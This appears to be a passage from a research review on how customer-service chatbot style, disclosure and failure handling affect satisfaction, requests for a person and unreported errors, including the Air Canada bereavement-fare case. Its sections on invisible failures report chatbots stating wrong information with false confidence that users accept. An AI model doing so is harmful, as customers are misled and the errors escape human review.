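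The most likely reason is that these customers knew they could ask for a person. They learned this from the welcome message, while Lisa's name and manner stayed the same. The result is evidence that customers need to find a route to a person, the last step before a human review. It doesn't show whether a friendlier Lisa would have received fewer requests.

The disclosure also increased transfers that nobody requested. Customers who read the welcome message wrote 8.8 words per message, compared with 7.1 in the group that received neither disclosure, and they used fuller sentences. Lisa's software processed fuller sentences less well than keywords, so it passed more messages to employees. Employees sent an average of 1.03 replies per chat instead of 0.74. The researchers estimated that human involvement cost 38–70% more across the disclosure groups. Customers' problems were solved to about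 the same extent.

To find out why people wrote differently, Gnewuch and colleagues asked 288 online participants to query an unexpectedly high phone bill. On a seven-point scale, concern about making a good impression averaged 2.74 without disclosure and 3.66 with the welcome message. Participants seemed to feel it would be rude to type "wrong bill" to a person.

The field experiment gives no sign that wanting to make a good impression leads customers to complain less. Customers who knew about the human colleague wrote more courteously, but they also made more requests for an employee, and their messages were slightly more negative. They may have been venting to the person they hoped was reading, or they may have been annoyed at getting the chatbot while a person was available. This is only indirect evidence about style, because a real colleague is different from a chatbot with a human name.

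Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats, although customers explicitly asked for an employee in only 3.3%. But if Lisa matched a message to the wrong reply with high confidence, no employee saw it at that point.

### Choosing the chatbot or the live agent

Some customers decide whether to use a chatbot before the conversation begins. Kagan and colleagues ran experiments in which online participants chose between waiting in line for a live agent, who always solved the problem, and using a chatbot that served them immediately but sometimes failed. After a failure, they had to wait for the live agent anyway. Each participant made 33 such choices and then sat through three of them in real time, so a bad choice could waste their time.

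Suppose every stage takes 20 seconds. The live agent takes 40 seconds, 20 in line and 20 in service. The chatbot takes 20 seconds, plus 40 more if it fails. With a 50% success rate, the chatbot also averages 40 seconds, and with a 75% success rate it averages 30. For anyone who wants to save time, the chatbot is therefore the better choice whenever its success rate is above 50%.

Participants chose the chatbot much less often than that, mostly for reasons unrelated to its being a machine. In one version, the channels had no labels and their outcomes were certain, so they differed only in that one had an extra stage. Participants should have chosen that channel in 5.5 of every 11 decisions, but they chose it in 4.47 when the stages were short and 4.32 when they were long. People dislike being passed from one stage to another, and adding the risk of failure put them off further. Kagan and colleagues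 call these two dislikes together "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to deal with a first stage that may only lead to a second.

Labelling the channels "chatbot" and "live agent" made no clear difference when waits were short, but reduced use of the chatbot when waits were long. In a separate test where the two performed equally well, about half of the participants (56 of 113) chose the live agent. Participants chose the chatbot 7.0 percentage points less often when the live agent was a real person, played by a research assistant over chat.

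Companies can reduce the reluctance without changing the chatbot's personality:

- **Showing the average total time for each channel** raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 points when waits were long, but had no significant effect when they were short.
- **Having the chatbot admit when it could not help**, instead of always offering a solution, raised its use by 5–10 points for short waits in the choices where it saved time. It made no significant difference for long ones.
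- **Shortening the wait after a failure** also made participants more willing to try the chatbot. Kagan and colleagues estimate from a model, not a live trial, that giving these customers priority in the queue could cut staffing costs by 11.5–14.7%.

Choosing a live agent at the start is the closest of the three outcomes to asking for a person. But customers choose before the chatbot has said anything, so the choice can't be a response to a wrong answer. Nobody in these experiments had to request a transfer either, because a chatbot failure led automatically to the live agent. In a real chat, the dislike of being transferred might even discourage requests, since reaching a person mid-chat means joining a new queue and perhaps explaining everything again.

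### How style compares with other changes

| Study | Change | Behaviour | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schanke and colleagues | All three humanlike features | Completed a sale | +10.8 |
| Schanke and colleagues | Name, casual wording and typing cues only | Completed a sale | About +5 |
| Adam and colleagues | Name, small talk and empathy | Agreed to a questionnaire | +21 |
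| Xu and colleagues | Filler words | Showed interest in a load | +19.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot says it is an AI | Responded to the call | −11.1 |
| Kagan and colleagues | Average times shown, long waits | Chose the chatbot | Up to +20 |
| Kagan and colleagues | Chatbot admits failure, short waits | Chose the chatbot | +5 to +10 |

On these figures, style can matter about as much as changes to the service process. The dislike of an extra stage is of similar size, at 4.47 choices out of 11 instead of 5.5, or about 9 percentage points fewer. But the starting points are very different. Adding 10.8 points to 2.6% multiplies sales by five, whereas adding 21 points to 63% is an increase of a third. Kagan and colleagues also left the chatbot's language and style out of their experiments, so the experiments don't show whether a friendlier chatbot would have overcome gatekeeper aversion.

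For a company that wants more customers to use its chatbot, showing waiting times and admitting failure have an advantage over a name and small talk, which may persuade the same customers without giving them accurate information about whether the chatbot can help.

### The trial that is missing

No randomised trial seems to have varied only a service chatbot's style and counted how often customers then asked for a person. Gnewuch and colleagues counted these requests, but every customer spoke to the same chatbot, Lisa. Schanke, Adam, Xu and their colleagues varied style but measured other outcomes. Requests for a person rose for a time in the telecom deployment, but the whole system had changed, not just the chatbot's style.

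A trial to fill this gap would randomly assign customers to a plain or a humanlike version of the same chatbot. Both versions would have to give the same answers, follow the same rules for transferring a case and have the same button for reaching an agent. The researchers would count transfers that customers requested separately from those the bot initiated, and follow customers for some weeks to record formal complaints and repeat contacts. Reviewers who didn't know which version each customer had used would also need to check a random sample of chats for errors.

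Such a trial would have to be large. If 3.3% of customers ask for a person, as in Lisa's chats, detecting a drop of a quarter would take about 6,500 chats per version. (This assumes the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.)

The more important comparison is among customers who received a wrong answer, and it needs many more chats. Suppose 5% of chats contain an error and 20% of the affected customers ask for a person. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, the researchers would need about 900 faulty chats per version. They would have to check around 18,000 chats per version to find them, or 36,000 in total.

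An online experiment could test this by giving about 1,800 volunteers the same wrong refusal. But volunteers would know that the boots aren't theirs, so the experiment would have to put some of their payment at stake, much as Kagan and colleagues put participants' time at stake.

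## What happens when the customer is angry or the chatbot has failed?

People usually complain because something has gone wrong, so a chatbot's style matters most when the customer arrives angry or the chatbot has just failed to help. In some experiments on these situations, a humanlike style made customers less satisfied, and in others it made them more forgiving. The participants knew they had a problem, so the results are relevant to whether customers speak up but not to whether they notice an error. None of the experiments counted complaints that customers actually filed.

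### Anger in 461,689 chats

In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed 461,689 chats between customers of an international mobile phone company and its chatbot, from September 2016 to August 2017. The chatbot appeared as a cartoon young woman in casual clothes, and a profile page listed some of her likes and dislikes. Customers could rate the chat from one to five stars at the end. Only 7.5% did so, and the average rating was 2.16 stars.

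Every customer used the same chatbot, so the data can't show how people would have reacted to a less humanlike one. Crolic and colleagues counted how often each customer used the chatbot's name, assuming that customers who used it were treating the chatbot more like a person. They measured anger by the share of angry words in the customer's messages and controlled for how well the software had understood those messages. Customers who used angry words gave lower ratings if they also used the chatbot's name. Using the name made no significant difference to ratings from customers who used no angry words.

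This is weak evidence about style. Customers used the name only 0.03 times per chat on average, and the link between name, anger and ratings was only just significant (p = 0.05). Customers also chose whether to use the name, and someone who is losing patience may use it for emphasis. In a further analysis, customers who used the name were more likely to be angry.

Crolic and colleagues also report that the name lowered ratings almost as much among customers whose anger was one standard deviation below average, but this figure looks like a mistake. Average anger was so close to zero that one standard deviation below it would be a negative number of angry words. The published figure matches their model only if the minus sign is dropped.

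In the chats, angrier customers were slightly less likely to leave a rating, so a company that relies on ratings will hear a little less from its angriest customers.

### Jamie and the broken camera

Crolic and colleagues then ran four experiments in which they controlled the chatbot's style. Paid online participants imagined that they needed a camera for a trip. In the first experiment, the camera had arrived broken and a replacement would come too late. Some read a version meant to make them angry, in which the camera had also arrived late and customer service had kept them on hold and passed them between representatives.

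Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant". Jamie had a face with a neutral expression and referred to itself as "I". The two versions otherwise handled the problem the same way. In the later experiments, participants wanted to know whether a camera had a certain feature and whether it would arrive in time.

| Experiment | People analysed | Participants compared | Outcome | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
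|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera | 197 | Angry | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| | | Neutral | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Solved or unsolved query | 365 | Angry, query unsolved | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Expectations measured | 171 | Angry | Intention to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Expectations lowered | 302 | Angry, no warning | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
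| | | Angry, warned not to hope for much | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 4.25 | 4.32 (not significant) |

Angry participants rated Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, about half a star lower than the plain one, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the average opinion of the company among participants who used a version of Jamie without a face was 4.69, between the scores for the other two versions but not significantly different from either. Style made no significant difference when the chatbot fully answered the query, but the difference in style's effect between solved and unsolved problems was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

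A bad mood alone did not produce the effect. In an extra experiment, participants read a sad version of the story and rated Jamie higher than the plain chatbot (2.53 stars against 1.90). Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, pushes people to act and to look for someone to blame.

It is less clear how angry a customer has to be before Jamie does harm. When separate groups rated how angry the stories would make them, the "neutral" story about the broken camera scored 5.46 out of 7, the same as the "angry" story in the later experiments. Yet Jamie did no harm in the experiment with the neutral story and did harm in the next three. The stories and outcomes also differed, and only about 50 people took part in each of these checks, but the results don't show a company how angry a customer should be before it switches to a plainer chatbot.

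### Why a name can cost satisfaction

Crolic and colleagues attribute their results to expectancy violation, which happens when a product or service is worse than the customer expected. They propose that a name and a face lead people to expect a capable assistant. If the chatbot then performs no better than a plain one, customers are more disappointed, and angry customers punish the company for it.

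The third experiment measured this gap by having participants rate, before the chat, how much they expected the chatbot to do for them and, afterwards, how much it had done. Expectations averaged 5.50 for Jamie and 4.94 for the plain chatbot. The ratings afterwards averaged 3.88 and 4.09, which is not a significant difference. The average drop was therefore 1.62 points for Jamie and 0.85 for the plain chatbot, even though both had done the same job.

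Jamie disappointed neutral participants too, so the theory also requires that angry people react more strongly to the same disappointment. The evidence for this is weaker. Crolic and colleagues tested whether raised expectations explained buying intentions better for angry participants than for neutral ones, and the result was not significant.

The last experiment is more persuasive because it changed expectations directly. Some participants read beforehand that the chatbot would do its best but that some situations were too complex for it, so "please don't get your hopes too high." Among angry participants who read this warning, those who chatted with Jamie thought no worse of the company than those who chatted with the plain chatbot. But only about half of the change came from higher ratings of the company after chatting with Jamie (3.90 to 4.32), and the rest came from lower ratings after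 chatting with the plain chatbot (4.63 to 4.25). Such a warning may therefore help a company with a humanlike chatbot but hurt one with a plain chatbot.

If expectancy violation works as Crolic and colleagues describe, there is reason to doubt that a humanlike style keeps angry customers quiet. A customer who expected a humanlike chatbot to sort out her refund, and finds that it can't, has an extra reason to object. She may also have a reason to give up, since the anger in these experiments showed up as a lower intention to buy.

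### When the chatbot responds to feelings

Jamie's humanlike features were mainly a name, a face and the word "I". Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang studied expressions of empathy instead. In three experiments published in *MIS Quarterly*, some of which used a live chatbot built on a large language model, chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions. According to the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), this often made customers see the chatbot as less competent, think less of the service and feel less satisfied, although empathy from a human employee still helped.

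The researchers attribute this to reactance, the negative response people have when they feel somebody is threatening their control or crossing their boundaries. Participants disliked the idea that a machine could recognise their emotions and respond to them. Yin says in University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* that a chatbot's empathy "can feel intrusive and undermine trust". In an earlier study of chatbots that express positive emotion, the same three researchers also found that people reacted worse to a chatbot than to a human. Yin says in McGill University's *Bots with feelings* that this is because people don't expect chatbots to have feelings.

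Reactance and expectancy violation both make a humanlike chatbot less welcome. A disappointed customer thinks the chatbot has done too little, while one who feels reactance thinks it has gone too far and might object even if it solved the problem. Asking for a person would be a natural way to regain control, so reactance could plausibly increase those requests. The university's accounts report effects on perceived competence, service quality and satisfaction, but not on transfers to a person.

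The effect of empathy may also depend on what the chatbot is sympathising about. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) compared empathy for a bad experience with a product or service with empathy for the chatbot's own failure. For example, if the heel came off a customer's new boots, a chatbot could show the first kind by writing "I understand how upsetting it is when new boots break". If it had misread her message three times, it could show the second kind by writing "I understand how upsetting it is to repeat yourself".

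In their account, empathy about the boots makes the chatbot seem warmer and improves the customer's view of the service, but empathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent and worsens her view. They call the evidence from their laboratory experiments suggestive. The distinction doesn't cover apologies, since a chatbot can apologize for a mistake without claiming to know how the customer feels.

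An experiment on anger at work fits this distinction. Li and Shih asked more than 1,200 people to describe an incident and then had them talk to a chatbot or a human expert. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people were less angry after talking to a chatbot that responded with empathy than to one that did not. The empathetic chatbot did about as well as a human who kept strictly to the facts. However, the chatbot had not caused the incident, and participants were not asking it for a refund.

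### Where a humanlike style helped after a failure

In other experiments, customers reacted less harshly to a chatbot's failure if the chatbot was humanlike. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues measured brand avoidance, the deliberate rejection of a brand that one could easily buy and afford. They ran two experiments on booking a restaurant table, with 296 and 169 people, and one on booking a doctor's appointment, with 176 people. After a failure, people wanted to avoid the brand most if a plain chatbot had served them, less if the chatbot was humanlike and least if the agent was a person. A humanlike chatbot that wrote in a sociable style also led to less avoidance than one that kept to the task.

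Kuanr and colleagues explain this with a theory of how people cope with stress. People tend to act or look for help when they feel able to change a situation, and to withdraw when they feel powerless. The researchers argue that customers apply the habits of human conversation to a humanlike chatbot and so feel more able to put things right. If so, the same style that makes customers less likely to avoid the brand could also make them more likely to complain.

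A chatty style also did better than a formal one in an experiment with 141 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform. They imagined ordering shoes for a trip and running into late delivery, faulty goods and a complicated return. Then they read a screenshot of a chat in which a chatbot, either formal or chatty but with the same robot picture, failed to help. On five-point scales, satisfaction averaged 3.80 with the chatty chatbot and 2.88 with the formal one, and willingness to buy again or recommend the shop averaged 3.82 and 2.84. The chatty version seemed warmer to participants, which explained part of the difference.

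The gap in satisfaction is about one standard deviation, more than twice the drop Crolic and colleagues found among angry participants. But people who read a screenshot have little to judge except the tone. They had no shoes to return and hadn't spent ten minutes trying to get an answer, so the effect on real customers is probably smaller.

*No Hard Feelings* contradicts the *MIS Quarterly* experiments most directly. Participants tried to settle a service problem with a voice assistant that either showed empathy or did not, and the interaction either failed or went smoothly. When the assistant showed empathy, participants were more satisfied and less verbally aggressive, and both effects were larger when the interaction failed. They were also more inclined to see the assistant as having a mind, which made it feel more like a social presence. Three other experiments, with 643 people in total,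 also found that a conversational agent's empathic wording raised satisfaction and made the agent seem warmer and more competent.

### What the chatbot writes after it fails

Chatbots differ in how they respond to messages they can't interpret. One research team typed random letters into 101 chatbots run by businesses, educational institutions and public authorities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of the 74 that accepted free text, 34 asked the user to rephrase and 12 asked for the user's understanding. Most of the other 28 gave only a short error message.

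The team then tested the three responses on 178 people from two European universities. Participants imagined asking an electronics shop's chatbot three questions about a camera, and it failed to understand the last one. Satisfaction averaged 1.79 out of 7 when the chatbot only apologized and said it had not understood. It averaged 2.60 when the chatbot asked customers to be understanding about its limited abilities, and 2.93 when it asked for simpler wording. The last two scores did not differ significantly.

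The appeal for understanding made the chatbot seem warmer but not more competent, while the request to rephrase made it seem more competent and somewhat warmer. Satisfaction was more strongly linked to seeming competent than to seeming warm. The pattern was the same after the chatbot's first failure in a second experiment, in which 237 Americans imagined booking a restaurant table. A company can therefore get at least as much goodwill from a useful instruction as from an appeal to the customer's kindness. Both messages still left people dissatisfied, scoring well below the midpoint of the scale in the first experiment.

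An appeal for understanding differs from an empathy expression because the chatbot asks the customer to sympathize with it rather than claiming to sympathize with her. The appeal did better than the bare error message, although one might expect it to annoy people even more.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that blamed its mistakes on its working conditions. It helped 244 participants label pictures of buses, animals and fruit, getting the first 12 right and the last eight wrong. It then apologised, complained of dust, poor cooling and long hours, and promised to do better. The researchers varied whether it had a human name and picture, whether it expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis.

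Participants were more willing to help the chatbot in future if it had expressed emotion, averaging 4.11 out of 5 against 3.76 if it had not. The human name and picture made no significant difference to this willingness (p = 0.158), and neither did the emojis. All three features made people more supportive in the chat itself. The researchers scored 976 messages on a nine-point scale, where a score below 4 meant that the participant ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings, and a score between 4 and 6 meant mild reassurance, such as "That's okay, don't worry. We all make mistakes." Converted back from the paper's logarithms, the typical score was about 1.7 with none of the features and 4.4 with all three.

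That sentence is close to what critics of friendly chatbots fear, since the participant comforts a chatbot that has just been wrong eight times in a row. But the questionnaire's example of help was correcting a wrong label, so the same emotional style made people more willing to correct the chatbot as well as to excuse it. If a customer tells only the chatbot that its answer was wrong, and no employee reads the chat, the error still escapes human review.

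The task was also very different from customer service. Participants saw on screen whether each label was correct, so they could not miss the errors, and a wrong label did not put a refund at risk.

### Why the results conflict

Whether customers were already angry when the chat began explains some of the disagreement. Jamie did worse only with angry participants, while the people in the restaurant experiments by Kuanr and colleagues wanted a table and had no obvious grievance until the chatbot failed. But anger doesn't make every humanlike feature harmful. The Chinese participants had read about a late delivery and faulty shoes, much as the angry participants in the first Jamie experiment had read about a late and broken camera, and they still preferred the chattier chatbot. The people in Li and Shih's experiment were angry too, and empathy calmed them.

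Who caused the problem doesn't fully explain the results either. Han and colleagues' distinction fits the workplace experiment, in which the chatbot was not to blame. It fits less well with *No Hard Feelings*, where empathy helped more when the interaction itself had failed. Customers may also blame the company more than the chatbot. Kuanr and colleagues cite research by Pavone and colleagues (2023) in which customers did this because they thought the chatbot had less control over the process.

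A chatbot's style seems to matter less when it solves the customer's problem. In the camera experiments, Jamie's disadvantage disappeared when the chatbot gave a complete answer. But this can't explain why style helps in one experiment and hurts in another, because the chatbots in the Chinese experiment and in those by Kuanr and colleagues also failed. Solving the problem is still the most practical consideration for companies. In a randomised field experiment at a large insurance company, a chatbot that worked with customers to clear up misunderstandings could resolve more of them and soften their effects, which helps customers whatever the chatbot is called.

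The most useful explanation is which cue the researchers varied and when customers saw it. Participants in the Jamie experiments saw the name before the chat began, when it could still raise their expectations. The Chinese participants stated their expectations before they saw any of the chat, so a chatty style could not have raised them and could only soften a disappointment that was coming anyway. The appeals for understanding came after the failure and, if anything, lowered expectations by describing the chatbot's abilities as limited.

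On this reading, a humanlike style does harm when it leads customers to expect more competence than the chatbot has, and helps when it makes a failure easier to bear. The same chatbot could do both, if its name raises expectations at the start and its warm tone later makes customers less upset when it fails. That would also explain why the number of humanlike features predicts so little.

Timing doesn't explain all of these results. The humanlike chatbot in the experiments by Kuanr and colleagues should also have raised expectations before it failed, yet people avoided the brand less. Perhaps it did raise them, but calm customers didn't hold the disappointment against the company, as with the neutral participants who met Jamie. The *MIS Quarterly* experiments and *No Hard Feelings* also had opposite results, although both tested empathy during the conversation.

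Differences in wording may explain that last conflict, since people may accept a machine that acknowledges their frustration more easily than one that claims to share it. *No Hard Feelings* also used a spoken voice, which may make sympathy seem more natural than it does in text. An experiment could test both explanations by using each kind of wording to respond to the same customer problem, in both speech and text.

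### Would these customers have complained?

Low ratings and stated intentions to leave are different from complaints. In the telecom company's calls from 2019, fewer than 1% of the conversations that sounded negative led to a complaint. A chatbot's style could therefore lower satisfaction by half a star and hardly change the number of complaints, or it could change complaints a lot among the few people who make them. A company can't tell from the average rating which has happened.

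Participants can also overstate how they would react. A participant loses nothing by ticking a box to say she would never buy from the company again, but a real customer with the same opinion may come back next month because the shop's prices are low.

In some experiments, participants also never had to decide whether to ask for a person. When the query about the camera remained unsolved, the chatbot told every participant that a representative would contact them. The results therefore can't show whether people would have asked Jamie for a person more or less often than they would have asked the plain chatbot.

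Each of the measured outcomes could move with complaints or against them:

- **Satisfaction** may fall before a customer complains, but she may also close the window and say nothing.
- **Brand avoidance** can replace a complaint, because a customer who has already decided to leave gains less by arguing.
- **Verbal aggression** is something participants actually did, which makes it better evidence than an imagined intention. But a customer can ask politely for a person.
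- **Willingness to help the chatbot** may lead to a correction in the chat without any request for a person.

The opposing effects could also nearly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers a wrong answer and they all notice. Of these, 200 are angry, in line with the upper estimate of 20% that Crolic and colleagues cite for hostile or complaining callers. With a plain chatbot, half of the angry customers and a tenth of the other 800 ask for a person, which makes 180 requests. With a humanlike one, the angry customers are more disappointed and 55% of them ask for a person, but the calmer ones are more forgiving and only 8% of them do, which makes 174 requests.

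These rates are invented, but they show what a company could miss. Requests from calm customers have dropped by a fifth, from 80 to 64, and more of the remaining requests come from angry customers. But total escalations have fallen by only six, so most managers would conclude that the new style made no difference. If calm customers tend to have different problems from angry ones, such as small overcharges rather than lost parcels, agents will see fewer of the calm customers' problems.

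## How many chatbot errors never reach a complaint?

Customers leave errors unreported even when the chatbot has no name, face or friendly manner. A company needs to know how many errors already go unreported before it can judge whether a humanlike style increases that number. The usual feedback is sparse, with only 0.58% of the Chinese telecom company's conversations leading to a complaint and 7.5% of the mobile phone company's chats receiving a rating.

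No published study seems to have measured what share of a customer-service chatbot's errors customers report, since that would require finding the unreported errors too. The closest estimate comes from people who used ChatGPT for all kinds of tasks.

### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations to find out how often something went wrong without any overt sign from the user. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of anonymised chats from people who agreed to their publication in return for free access to ChatGPT.

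Three AI models separately tagged signals in each conversation, such as a factual error, false confidence or a user repeating a request. One of the models then used these tags to label whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. A failure was visible if the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or restating the request. It was invisible if the user did not react, and mixed if the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

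The models found a failure in 62,557 conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 9% were mixed and 12% were visible.

The first version of the paper put the invisible share of failures at 78%, using a different method. A single model labelled 168,563 conversations and found a failed task in only 18% of them, compared with about 63% in the later version. The invisible share hardly changed when the definition of failure became much broader, which is somewhat reassuring, but the number of failures depends heavily on that definition. Many failures were also not errors like a wrong refund decision, since an answer that missed the point could count too.

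For the first version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations next to the model's labels and judged the labels to be good. That is a weak check, because people who have seen a label may be inclined to agree with it. For the later version, annotators judged whether a conversation had failed, and how visibly. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 when they worked from the tags but 0.62 when they worked from the conversation alone. Some of the agreement in the first case therefore comes from annotators drawing the same conclusion from the same tags.

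The tags themselves were less reliable. Agreement averaged 0.58 for tags about the user's behaviour and 0.47 for tags about the AI's. It was higher on whether a user had corrected the AI (0.70) than on whether the AI had got a fact wrong (0.49).

### Eight types of failure

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation can belong to more than one. Four seem especially likely in customer service:

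- **The confidence trap:** the AI presents wrong information as certain and the user accepts it. The boots customer's refusal is an example.
- **The silent mismatch:** the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question. A customer asks how to pause her broadband contract while she is abroad, and the chatbot explains how to cancel it.
- **The walkaway:** the user stops writing although the problem remains. A customer asks where her parcel is, receives a link to a tracking page she has already checked, and closes the chat.
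- **The partial recovery:** the AI puts right only part of what went wrong. A customer points out two incorrect charges and the chatbot refunds one.

A company that tracks only its containment rate would count all four conversations as successes.

In the drift, the conversation moves away from what the user wanted. In the contradiction unravel, the AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change. In the death spiral, the AI keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections. Customers would usually notice this repetition, so the death spiral should produce more requests for a person than the other types. The mystery failure covers failed conversations that the other types don't explain.

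The relative frequency of the failure types is uncertain. The drift was the most common in the first version, where the walkaway accounted for only 5.9% of failures, but the walkaway was the most common in the later version. The walkaway is also hard to identify from the conversation alone, because a satisfied user may stop writing too. Annotators who read only the conversation agreed about it just 49% of the time. These rankings are therefore a poor basis for a company to decide which errors to look for first.

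### From ChatGPT to a service chatbot

The 79% figure probably overstates how often customers stay silent about a failure within a service chat. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of conversations had only one user message and one reply. A user who never writes again can't show dissatisfaction in the log, so almost any failure there counts as invisible. Among conversations with more than one exchange, the invisible share fell to 50%. That is a better starting point for customer service, where chats often need more than one exchange because the chatbot has to ask for details such as an order number.

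Even when a customer reacts to an error in the chat, an employee may not learn of it. If she rephrases her question, only the chatbot receives the message. She may also say nothing in the chat and phone the company the next day. WildChat's users had no shop or airline to complain to and usually no refund to lose, so their logs can't show how many customers of a company would pursue a problem outside the chat.

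The models that labelled the conversations also lacked information needed to judge a service chatbot. A model that wasn't given the shop's extended returns period would find nothing wrong with the boots customer's chat. It would also miss a wrong account balance, because the correct figure is in the bank's database and not in the chat. Labels based only on transcripts could therefore miss some of the most expensive errors.

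Users seem to object more when they can check an answer. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. A customer can check whether a chatbot sent her a receipt, but she may have no easy way to check whether it applied a returns policy correctly.

The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' prompts to four newer models. The share of failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. That second result was almost inevitable, because no user was present to object to the new answers. The rerun therefore doesn't show whether people notice when newer models fail.

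### Practised users object more

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined whether users who are more skilled with AI are more likely to react to its failures. They sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. A model rated the user's skill in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. The main analysis covers 20,969 conversations and excludes two large groups of near-identical chats.

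| User's skill | Chats with a failure | Failures that were invisible | Mixed | Visible | Chats in which the user missed something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 24% | 85.6% | About 2% | 12% | About 21% |
| High | 64% | 22.1% | About 19% | 59% | About 26% |

(The mixed shares are what remains after the other two. The last column multiplies the share of chats with a failure by the share of failures that were invisible or mixed.)

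Skilled users experienced more failures because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. They also reacted to far more of their failures. But if the mixed failures are included, they missed something in slightly more of their chats than the least skilled users did. Even the reactions of the users most inclined to push back are therefore an incomplete record of the failures.

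Part of the link between skill and visible failures comes from how the model rated skill. Users scored higher if they questioned the AI's answers and refined them over several messages, and passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low skill. So pushing back both raises a user's skill rating and makes a failure visible. Potts and Sudhof still found a link after adjusting for conversation length and task complexity, but those adjustments don't remove the overlap between the two ratings.

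Whether skill causes people to object or partly consists of objecting, the errors that employees hear about come disproportionately from customers who argue with the chatbot. Someone who types "refund boots" and accepts the first reply hardly appears in the record, although she may need help more. Potts and Sudhof recommend that designers encourage users to question answers instead of making every conversation as frictionless as possible. A service chatbot could do this by showing the rule it applied and the purchase date it used, so that the boots customer could spot the mistake.

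### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways customers respond when a company lets them down. They can leave (exit) or tell the company what is wrong (voice). Loyalty can keep customers long enough for them to try speaking up. A company learns less from exit than from voice, because it can see sales fall without knowing why.

The boots customer sees no reason to complain or leave. When a dissatisfied customer does leave a chat, the company may not recognise that they were dissatisfied, because satisfied customers close the window too.

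Contact centres with human agents have the same difficulty. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who give up while waiting for an agent but leave the chat open. The software then assigns them to an agent, who writes to them after they have left.

These customers are hard to count because many write their question while they wait. If a customer writes nothing more after the agent answers, she may have left before the answer arrived, or she may have read it and not replied. The message times look the same in both cases. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts such customers as served.

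At 17 Western companies, an average of 22% of conversations fitted this ambiguous pattern, ranging from 3% to 70%. These figures are upper limits on silent abandonment because some of the customers got their answer, though the paper's abstract presents the range as the share who abandon silently.

To find out how many customers had really left, Castellanos and colleagues examined 332,978 conversations at an American telecommunications company in May 2017. Of these, 24.4% were ambiguous. They read a random sample of 650 ambiguous conversations and judged that 308 customers had abandoned the queue and 342 had received service. They then trained a statistical model on the wording of these conversations, the waiting time and the time the agent had spent. In a test, the model identified 85% of the customers who had left and 76% of those who had received service.

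The model classified 51.8% of all the ambiguous conversations as silent abandonment, which is 12.6% of all conversations. The hand-read sample alone would put that share at 11.6%, so the result doesn't depend much on the model's mistakes. Another 5.1% of customers closed the app while waiting, which the company could see. Total abandonment was therefore 17.7%, more than three times the figure in the company's records.

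The customers missing from those records had also waited longer. The company believed that customers who gave up did so after an average of 7.3 minutes. Including the silent customers raises that average to 15.9 minutes, which implies that the silent group waited about 19 minutes. A manager who relied on the known cases would have underestimated both how many customers gave up and how long they waited.

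These conversations involved no chatbots, and people left because of the wait rather than a wrong answer, so the figures don't estimate unreported chatbot errors. They do show that a company can lose one customer in eight during a chat and still record the conversation as service. Automated telephone menus create similar uncertainty, since callers hang up without indicating whether they got what they needed. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of callers to one such system had abandoned it.

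Silence is also hard to interpret while a chat is still open. In *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026) used messages and their timing to predict whether a conversation had effectively ended. Closing a chat too early can bring the customer back with the same problem, while waiting too long wastes an agent's time.

Chatbot errors can also go unreported when a customer asks for a person and has to wait in a queue. If she gives up after 19 minutes, the company counts a requested transfer, but the agent who opens the conversation can't ask her what went wrong.

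### Air Canada's contradictory web page

Moffatt's dispute became public through the Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, but Air Canada could have found the chatbot's error much earlier without a customer complaint. The chatbot's answer allowed claims after travel, but the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on the airline's website that excluded them. An employee could have found the contradiction in minutes by comparing the chatbot's answers about refunds with the pages they linked to.

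Air Canada argued in its defence that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Moffatt's refund application was another warning. It arrived six days after the chat, when Moffatt had already flown one way at the full fare, but the airline did not admit the error until Moffatt sent the screenshot in February. If applicants had been required to state on the refund form where they had read about the 90-day period, staff would have been led to the chatbot straight away. Several claims that mentioned the same non-existent rule would have been an even clearer sign of the error.

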